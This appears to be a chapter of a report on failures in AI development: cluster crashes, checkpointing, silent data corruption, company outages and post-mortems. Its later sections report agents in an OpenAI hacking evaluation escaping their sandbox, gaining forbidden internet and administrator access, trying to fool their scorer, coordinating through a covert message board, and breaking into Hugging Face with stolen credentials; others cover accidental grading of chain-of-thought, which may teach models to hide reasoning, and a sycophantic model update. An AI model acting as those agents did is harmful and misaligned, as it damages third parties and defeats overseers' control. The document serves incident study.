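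The system next tries to isolate the faulty machine. If the alarm clearly identifies one machine, the system stops the run and removes that machine. Otherwise it tests the machines, and if they all pass, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the run. If training fails again, it undoes recent code changes. Across 19 large jobs, removing a machine after a live check solved 32.5% of failures, restarting alone solved 22.7%, and undoing code changes solved 9.2%.

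As a last resort, which only 1.2% of failures needed, the system reruns a smaller version of the job on groups of machines to find the faulty one. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. The system splits them into six groups of four neighbours, and the group containing machines 12 to 15 gives wrong results. It then regroups them by taking every sixth machine, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 gives wrong results. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so it is the faulty one.

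When a run freezes without an error message, ByteRobust often removes a whole group of eight machines, although usually only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept this waste because searching for the exact cause first would leave thousands of other chips idle. Engineers can examine the removed machines later.

Spare machines then take over. They have already passed their checks and loaded the software, so they can start at once. ByteDance keeps enough to cover 99% of cases, which means four for a job on 1,024 machines. This calculation assumes machines fail independently, but a failed network switch can take out 32 machines together, and the job then has to wait for more replacements.

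Finally, the run restarts from a checkpoint. ByteRobust saves one after every training step, which slows training by less than 0.9%. Each machine keeps its part of the checkpoint in its own memory and sends a copy to a machine outside its group, so removing the group doesn't destroy both copies.

Safeguards can still cause problems in large training runs, as Perrow would expect. One of ByteDance's diagnostic tools accidentally removed a setting that kept the chips' speed constant, which slowed training.

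Smaller operators may find recovery harder. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) studied a South Korean cluster of 504 chips. Automatic restarts eventually resumed training in only four of 12 cases, after 73 attempts in total. Manual recovery did worse, with a success rate of 12.5%. The cluster had three spare machines, but operators often used up the spare capacity by setting aside machines they distrusted. The success rates published by Meta, Google and ByteDance are therefore probably higher than those of the industry as a whole.

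It is also hard to say which recovery method works best. *FailBench* (2026) reports that no earlier published study had compared the main methods on the same cluster with the same faults, and its own comparison used only eight chips.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but so does repeating work that a crash has wiped out. Suppose that each save stops training for s minutes, that the developer saves every T minutes, and that failures occur every M minutes on average. Saving then takes up about s/T of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys T/2 minutes of work on average, which costs T/(2M) of the time. In total,

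share of time lost ≈ s/T + T/(2M)

Saving more often reduces the second term but increases the first. Multiplied together, the two terms always give s/(2M), whatever T is. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best interval satisfies s/T = T/(2M), which gives

T = √(2sM)

If a save takes one minute and failures come three hours apart on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. The developer then loses about 5% of the time to saving and another 5% to repeating work.

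| Minutes between saves | Time lost to saving | Time lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| 19 | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 30 | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| 60 | 2% | 17% | 18% |

Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived this formula for mainframe computers. His example, with a 15-second save and 14.7 hours between failures, gave a checkpoint interval of 21 minutes. He treated failures as random but noted that in practice they cluster, because "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed ...".

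Developers still use the same reasoning. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on a model with a trillion parameters, derives the interval between saves this way and gives 48 minutes for the actual run. In the main phase of the run that Lablup studied, the interval was 133.5 minutes, about three times the best value. The formula implies that the longer interval lost less than one extra percentage point of running time, because failures were 56 hours apart on average and each save took only about 18 seconds.

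The biggest improvement has come from making saves faster. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that only the part of a save that pauses training counts as lost time, and that large systems do most of the saving in the background. If a save pauses training for two seconds instead of a minute, the best interval between saves in the example falls to about three and a half minutes, and the share of training time lost falls from 11% to about 2%.

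The formula leaves out restart time, which matters more as clusters grow. *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that, for jobs on more than 32 chips, the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of chips. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart after each one. That leaves eight of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%, however often the developer saves.

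They therefore changed the design so that one failure no longer stops the whole run. They divide the chips into groups, each with a complete copy of the model, and the groups combine their results after every step. When a chip fails, only its group stops. The others continue, and when the stopped group returns, it copies the current model from one of them. In a test with about 98,000 chips, this cut the delay from ten minutes to three, which they say raises the share of time spent training to 80%. Google uses a similar design. When part of its cluster fails, the rest continues at about 97% of normal speed, and each interruption delays training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more.

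Both Perrow and Leveson recommend this looser coupling, and these are good examples of it working. The size of the benefit at Meta is less certain. With a failure every 18 minutes, the larger cluster has nearly three times the failure rate per server of the 32,000-chip job. If it became as reliable as the smaller one, the old method would also spend about 80% of the time training. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant harm to the finished model from training through failures, but they tested this with only 256 chips.

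Tight coupling can also cause problems outside the cluster. When all the chips in the Llama 3 run paused or restarted together, their power demand could change by tens of megawatts at once, which Meta said stretched the limits of the power grid.

### Errors that raise no alarm

Silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong answer and keeps running, is harder to notice than a crash. Every machine contributes to each update of the model, so one wrong number can spread to all the machines in a single step.

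Google's *Gemini* (2023) expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found 18 incidents at ByteDance in 35 million chip-hours, which would be about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 chips. Most of the incidents set off no alarm in the training software.

The damage from silent errors varies widely. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent errors. In pretraining, the loss looked almost identical on both, although the models' internal values gradually drifted apart. When they trained an existing model further to answer questions, most faulty machines produced models about as good as those from healthy machines. But on one machine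 the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model got no questions right on a test where the healthy version scored 91%. These were short runs on single machines, so they don't measure how much damage builds up over months on a large cluster.

Testing chips in advance catches only some faults. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance and found that standard tests miss more than 60% of such chips. Some faults appear only when the chip processes particular data. Others develop with age. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before the chips entered service, while 40% appeared after about a year.

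Engineers may also misdiagnose a faulty chip, because bad data, a mistake in the code or poorly chosen settings can make the loss spike on healthy chips too. They usually respond to a spike by going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the suspect data or adjusting the settings, which does not repair a faulty chip. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which engineers ran the same training ten times from one checkpoint. The loss spiked in only some of the runs, and at a different step each time. A mistake in the code would normally cause a failure at the same step, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed that a GPU was defective.

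Repeating a training step exactly, with the same data, is the most useful way to tell a faulty chip from a problem in the data, code or settings. If the result changes, a chip is probably at fault; otherwise, one of the other causes is more likely. This works only if the developer has set up training so that healthy chips always give identical results. Zheng and colleagues found that this setup barely slowed training and cut debugging time by 70%.

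Google immediately repeats any training step that looks suspicious. It repeated about 0.25% of steps in the Gemini 2.5 run, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption. The rest were false alarms, but each caused little disruption because software handled it. Google says it can now find a faulty chip within minutes instead of many hours.

That method depends on something looking suspicious, and often nothing does. Lei and colleagues therefore check the arithmetic itself. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and their system calculates the row totals of the result in two ways. It adds up each row of the finished table, and it multiplies the first table by the row totals of the second. If the answers differ by more than rounding can explain, the system repeats the calculation when the chip would otherwise be idle and compares the results exactly. Together with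 other checks, this slowed training by 0.86%. Other methods later found only one incident it had missed, though some may have escaped every method.

### Damaged checkpoints

Young's formula assumes that someone notices a failure as soon as it happens, which isn't true of silent errors. Suppose that a chip starts corrupting the model at midnight, that the run saves a checkpoint every 19 minutes, and that the loss first spikes at 10 a.m. By then the developer has saved more than 30 damaged checkpoints. If the developer keeps only the latest 20, no clean copy is left.

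Fast recovery does not fix this kind of damage, because a checkpoint from the previous step is only seconds old and probably contains it too. A spare machine that copies the model from its neighbours also copies the damage. For a fault that visibly affects one step in 10,000, Zheng and colleagues estimate that training would save ten or more damaged checkpoints. They also estimate that finding the faulty chip by rerunning the job could take nearly three times as much computation as the whole training run. Their system instead compares results at selected points in the model, and lets training resume within about an hour.

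Early detection can prevent most of the damage from silent data corruption. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately introduced errors into small models and found that recomputing the latest step was effective if the system caught the error at once. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors in one part of the model's attention mechanism, which relates words to each other, did lasting damage. Checking the most vulnerable calculations may therefore be worthwhile even when checking everything would take too much computation.

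Developers also need to keep some older checkpoints and test them. At Meta, evaluations of the model revealed some silent errors that the training software had missed. In one case, 32 neighbouring values out of two trillion had suddenly become enormous. Meta traced all 37 interruptions from silent or numerical errors in its 32,000-chip job to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. Storage is the main cost of keeping old checkpoints. In the run that Lablup studied, each checkpoint took about 1.3 terabytes, and the total stored grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days.

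### Failures that a restart cannot fix

Crashes in training are frequent enough for engineers to practise on, easy to see and almost fully reversible, so recovery works well. Silent errors are harder to see and may take far longer to undo, but engineers can repeat a calculation to find out for certain whether it was wrong, which is rarely possible elsewhere in AI development.

Engineers can't detect a wrong objective by repeating a training step. If a faulty reward teaches a model to cheat, the chips may still do every calculation correctly, and the repeated step will give the same answer. The run could spend 97% of its time training and still produce a model that nobody should release. Old checkpoints would help only after someone had noticed the problem in another way.

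A checkpoint restores only the training run. If an agent deletes a customer's files during training, restoring a checkpoint from an hour earlier won't recover them, and the restored model may well do the same thing again.

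## Developers' reports on outages, training errors and withdrawn releases

After a faulty product reaches customers, staff have to find and remove the fault while people are using the service. Most of the public evidence on how well AI developers do this comes from their own post-mortems, which each cover one incident. Software researchers have also studied large numbers of failures together, and their main finding is about how small errors grow.

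### Errors that the software had already signalled

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues examined 198 serious failures that users had reported in five popular systems for storing and processing data across many machines. All five systems were designed to keep working when a machine fails, but 48 of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost data or normal access.

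In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures, the first fault caused only a minor error, which the software signalled, but faulty error-handling code (the instructions that run when something goes wrong) turned it into a disaster. Such code was at fault in only about a quarter of the other 150 failures. Failures with bad error handling were therefore catastrophic more than half the time, compared with about one in 30 of the rest.

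Many of the mistakes were elementary. A quarter of the catastrophic failures happened because the code ignored an error or only logged it. In one case, a programmer had written "TODO" where the clean-up step should have been. A rare restart then left jobs hanging across a cluster of 4,000 machines, and the operator had to log in to each machine. Yuan and colleagues estimate that simple tests of error-handling code would have caught the mistakes behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

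This is good evidence for trying to stop faults from escalating. The initial faults included broken hardware, programming mistakes and wrong settings, and nobody can eliminate all of those in a large data centre. But most of the catastrophic failures involved error-handling code, which engineers can test. The study doesn't include errors that the code handled correctly, because these never became failures for users to report, so it can't show how often bad error handling leads to catastrophic failure. One of the five systems also accounted for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures.

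Error handling can also defeat redundancy. In another of the 48 cases, a computer with damaged memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. The storage system held several copies of each block, but it accepted the reports without checking them. It marked good data as unrecoverable, and all users lost access to that data.

An AI developer has plenty of code that determines what happens when another component fails. If the monitor that approves an agent's commands doesn't reply, for example, the code must either block the command or let it through. A programmer may have chosen to let commands through during an early trial and then forgotten about it. The developer can find out what the code does by switching off the monitor in a test.

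### Outages that outlast their cause

Engineers who run large services have since given more attention to outages that continue after the original fault is gone. They call these metastable failures, which usually persist because the response to the failure creates more load.

Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. A fault stops it for a minute. Customers' apps wait ten seconds for an answer and then try again, up to three attempts in all, so requests soon arrive at 1,800 a second. When engineers repair the fault, the service starts on a backlog of about 90,000 requests, most of them from apps that have stopped waiting. By the time it reaches newer requests, the apps that sent them have stopped waiting too, so nobody gets a useful answer. The retries keep arriving faster than the service can clear them.

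Repairing the original fault does not end this outage. The engineers also have to discard the backlog or admit fewer customers until it shrinks. While every request fails and is retried twice, they can admit at most 333 new requests a second, a little over half the normal load. It is easier to prevent the problem, either by making apps wait longer before each retry or by having the service drop requests that are too old to matter.

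### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's products failed for several hours because of a change meant to improve reliability. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains that engineers had installed a new telemetry service, software that collects measurements, to better monitor the company's clusters of machines. Its settings made every machine send requests that took a lot of processing to the control plane, the part of a cluster that administers the rest. The requests took more processing in larger clusters, and they soon overwhelmed the control plane in most of the large ones.

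The machines that answer customers can run without the control plane for a while, but they need it to look up each other's addresses. Each machine kept a temporary copy of the addresses, and as these copies expired over about 20 minutes, services lost contact with one another. Their requests for new addresses added to the load on the control plane, which made the failure worse.

Engineers had tried the change on a test cluster the day before and found no problem, because the cluster was too small to reveal the fault. They had also checked how much memory and processing power the telemetry service used in every cluster, but not how much load it put on the control plane. Small test clusters are still usually useful, since three machines were enough to trigger 98% of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied.

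The temporary copies of addresses protected customers at first, but they also hid the damage. The change began to reach clusters at 2:51 p.m., but customers noticed nothing until 3:16, and by 3:20 the change had reached every cluster.

Engineers detected and diagnosed the problem quickly, receiving an alert at 3:13 and identifying the cause by 3:16. But they could only remove the telemetry service through the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. In parallel, they tried shrinking the clusters, blocking new administrative requests and adding capacity to the control plane. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38. Some clusters stayed slow even after engineers had regained control, because many services were trying to download what they needed at the same time. That part of the outage resembles a metastable failure.

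OpenAI promised to release infrastructure changes in stages, to monitor the health of the control plane as well as the products, and to give engineers a way to access the control plane during an overload. It also planned to deliberately release bad changes to test whether its systems would detect and reverse them. In the longer term, it wanted its products to depend less on the control plane.

Mauskop (2024) suggests in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* that OpenAI may have missed a simpler remedy. Mauskop's company, the cloud host Render, had experienced similar failures. If OpenAI's clusters were set up like Render's, a couple of lines of configuration could have made the outage much less severe.

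### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

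The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Perrow warned about this sort of interaction, which staff could not have found by testing each change alone.

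Before release, the standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and those results looked good too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. Managers released the model on the strength of the test results despite the testers' vague warning, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

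The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the problem. A user who enjoys flattery will reward it in training and approve of it again in the test. Testing the model on many more users would not have corrected this common-cause failure.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could tell that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, to reduce the flattery. They began restoring the previous version on Monday. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems, and users had the faulty model for up to five days.

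OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models already had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore anticipated the hazard, but had not required releases to pass a test for it.

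### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's models gave worse answers than they should have for several weeks in August and September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces this to three overlapping bugs.

The first error began on 5 August and sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long documents. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work between servers caused many more to be misrouted. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one request misrouted. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users could get poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

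The second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from an attempt to repair a fault found in December 2024. When a model writes, it calculates how likely each possible next word is, and this fault sometimes removed the most likely one. Engineers had added a workaround. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which now began to affect users.

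People started complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. At first it couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. Each bug had different symptoms on different types of hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The third bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were running.

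Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy tests, which would have made a small routing fault hard to detect. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers and every one of those answers was wrong, the score would fall to about 79.4%, but chance alone typically moves such a score by more than a point. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the score would fall to about 67%. That drop would be obvious, but it would appear only if the test questions went through the same faulty routing as customers' requests.

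Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and had deployed the fix across its own service by 16 September. It reversed the other two changes between 2 and 12 September. It also removed the hazard behind the third bug by replacing a fast approximate calculation with a slightly less efficient exact one. It said it would make its tests more sensitive and run them continuously on the live service.

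### Training that graded the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text for signs of misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring only what a model does. Developers try not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, because a model penalised for revealing misbehaviour there may learn to hide it and keep misbehaving.

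In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally broken this rule. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reported that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes were all in office work, the use of computers through a screen, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic later found it in 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7.

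Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. The company said that this and other errors in the model's development did not pose significant safety risks, but that the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more critical in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It points out that a separate, much smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic noticed that error, and Redwood thinks the company should then have changed its procedures enough to prevent a repeat. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

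Redwood argues that someone who inspected 100 random examples of the reward code's input would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance that none would appear among 100 is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000, though the inspector would still have to know what to look for. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including one.

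OpenAI's disclosure followed on 7 May. During some of the training of its recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, the models that graded answers also had access to the reasoning. OpenAI discovered this when it ran an automatic detector it had built on past training runs. Weeks earlier, Redwood Research had praised the company for apparently avoiding this mistake.

OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its findings. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely, mainly because access to the reasoning had not measurably changed the grades and the models' scores had stayed fairly constant on a test of how easily others can monitor their reasoning. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its test score, but it did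 not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, saying this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the error had raised. The remaining concern was about effects the tests could miss. The faulty grader was used on 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks. If the model mentioned wanting power in one in 1,000 of those attempts and the grader marked it down, that would affect only 15 in every million attempts overall, too few to show up in the averages. But the training was so extensive that the model might still have learned to stop mentioning it. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had taught the models to suppress such statements.

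Redwood also warned against focusing too much on this one mistake. Training on a model's final answers or on text from earlier models can also change its reasoning, and either might matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

### Why training errors are harder to undo

When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it had an earlier version ready that users had been content with. After a training error, a developer may have no suitable version to restore. If a faulty reward enters in the second week of a ten-week training run and staff notice it only at the end, they can return to the last clean checkpoint, but they lose more than eight weeks of training. They may prefer to train the finished model a little more and hope that this corrects the fault.

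Errors can also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Staff saw the increase but did not find it alarming. Months later, after GPT-5.4 had made the habit more obvious, they traced it to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. This reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers used the personality, but they contained two-thirds of all mentions of "goblin".

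Answers given without the Nerdy personality also began to mention more creatures, and some of the models' answers became training material for later models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it picked up the habit although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, telling the model to avoid mentioning such creatures. With the instruction, the model mentions them less often but still has the habit, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to remove the instruction.

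Mentions of goblins are easy to count, which made this investigation unusually simple. A learned tendency to leave certain thoughts out of written reasoning would be much harder to find, and it could spread in the same way. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's early training used transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the earliest models in that chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Correcting the reward code does not remove what later models have already inherited.

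### Staged release, rollback and emergency access

The less obvious the harm, the longer it lasted in these cases:

| Incident | When staff recognised a problem | How long the problem lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outage | 3 minutes before customers noticed | over 4 hours |
| GPT-4o update | about 3 days after release began | about 5 days |
| Anthropic's routing bug | about 3 weeks after it began | about 6 weeks on its own service |
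| OpenAI's goblins | within the month, but they thought it minor | at least 5 months |

A staged release gives a new version to a few users or machines first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Each stage has to last long enough for problems to appear. Suppose a change goes to 1% of machines, then 10%, then all of them, and its damage takes 20 minutes to show. If the steps are five minutes apart, every machine has the faulty change before anyone sees a problem, whereas only 1% have it if the steps are 30 minutes apart. The first group also has to resemble the rest, so for OpenAI's telemetry service it should have included one of the largest clusters.

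The A/B test of the GPT-4o update was already a staged release, and the users in it liked the model. More time and a representative group would not have prevented the failure, because staff were measuring the wrong thing. Anthropic also normally tries changes on a small group first, but its measurements were not sensitive enough. As well as crashes and delays, a developer needs to monitor the quality of answers by running tests with known correct answers through the live service. It should also compare complaints with a dated list of recent changes, since Anthropic did not immediately connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with the change it had made that day.

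Automatic rollback suits failures with a clear signal. If errors double within ten minutes of a change, software can restore the old version before an engineer responds. When the fault is subtler, a person usually has to decide whether to roll back. It helps to have a quick partial remedy ready, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT's instructions before restoring the old model. Rolling back can also go wrong if staff no longer remember what old code was for, as with the workaround at Anthropic. A developer should record why each workaround exists and test what happens without it before removing it.

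These measures don't help if the tools for stopping a failure depend on the system that is failing. OpenAI's engineers knew what to do within minutes but spent more than an hour getting into the system. Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access after the glass on a fire alarm, gives engineers a separate route with capacity that ordinary traffic cannot use up. A thief or a runaway agent could use it too, so the developer should keep its credentials away from agents and raise an alert whenever anyone uses it. The developer should also practise using it regularly so that it works in an emergency.

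### What developers choose to publish

All these accounts come mainly from the companies that made the mistakes. Customers had already noticed the outage, the flattery and the poor answers, so it would have been awkward for the companies to say nothing. Outsiders could not easily have discovered that a grader had access to a model's reasoning, and Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for disclosing it. Other developers may have made similar errors that they have not found or have decided not to mention.

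The companies also choose how much to explain. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, called OpenAI's first statement about GPT-4o "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller account that came a few days later. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share as much technical detail as it did about its three bugs. Anthropic also removed some passages from its risk update to protect commercial secrets or prevent misuse. OpenAI would not reveal the scale of its training, the figure Redwood Research most needed to judge whether a weak effect could have mattered. Redwood found OpenAI's case reasonable for a reader who trusts the company, but not at all convincing for one who suspects it of selecting the evidence.

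Notices that a company posts during an incident are harder to revise with hindsight. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) is a series of dated updates on its status page. The update of 12 September, posted five days before the company declared the incident over, records that one of the bugs had also affected the Opus 3 model. This matches the later post-mortem. But neither kind of report lets outsiders check whether a company has made the changes it promised.

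The number of post-mortems does not show which developer is safest. An AI developer that investigates its mistakes and publishes them may look worse than one that does neither, as the better-led hospital teams did in Edmondson's study.

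## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face accident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives times for the main events, often to the minute, so readers can work out how much time staff had to intervene at each stage.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To pass a task, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer, known as a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through Artifactory, a package storage service that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

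### From a missing file to a break-in

The trouble began in training on 12 May, two months before the break-in, when an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload a copy of a file it needed but could not reach. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login details.

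By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that gave them access to the internet. At about the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not report that anyone stopped the work.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

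The agents overloaded Artifactory, and it crashed late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that an intruder had administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login details and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

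Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message.

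The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But after reading the public paper describing ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised the agents' scores.

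On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent obtained some internal secrets from a Hugging Face server, and 26 minutes later those were on the board too. Agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. In less than 13 hours they went from running code on one server to controlling several clusters of machines as administrators. About 700 agents took part in the attack, running code on 41 servers and downloading four private collections of source code. One agent also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack.

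Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity around Artifactory. Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

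### The time available

The table shows how long OpenAI had at each point to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the agents before Hugging Face's secrets leaked at 04:38 on 11 July.

| Chance to intervene | Time left before the leak | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May: first message between agents | 59 days | none reported |
| About 26 May: a team sees messages and internet access | about 45 days | none reported |
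| 27 June: security alert | about two weeks | staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July: investigation of the outage | just over five days | staff rebuilt Artifactory, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July: agents regain internet access | 3 days and 4½ hours | none, because nobody noticed |

Stopping the agents would not have taken long. On 5 July staff took Artifactory offline within the day, and on 19 July they began stopping runs within six hours of the alert. Even if they had needed two full days to decide and act, they could have prevented the leak by starting in late May, on 27 June or on 5 July. People had seen the problem on the first two of those occasions, so the failure was in deciding how to respond.

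From 8 July onward, the failure was in detection. OpenAI's next alert came eight days after the first secrets leaked and almost six days after the last action that Hugging Face found in the agents' logs.

On 19 July detection worked, but the response was too slow. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 secrets that OpenAI had stored in the cloud. These included credentials for its security monitoring tool, one of the safeguards meant to catch the agents. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the machines Artifactory ran on. Staff would have had to respond more than twice as fast as they did to stop the agents from reading the secrets.

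The alert arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, and the investigation of the outage began on the Sunday after Independence Day. OpenAI does not say whether staffing affected its response, but all three events fell on weekends within a month, which is a good argument for holding drills at weekends.

Stopping the first runs was not enough. Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 parts of Artifactory that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model and its close relatives, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

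Dating the harm to 11 July also favours OpenAI, because agents had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, with credentials they had found online. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July break-in, but it was unauthorised use of another company's service, seven weeks before anyone at OpenAI treated the matter as a security incident.

### Hugging Face's detection and recovery

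Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security signals from everyday noise, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. Staff fixed the flaws the agents had used, removed their access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also began replacing others as a precaution.

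The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first secrets leaked. They spread through Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, and the company was too slow to prevent it. Most of the attack happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

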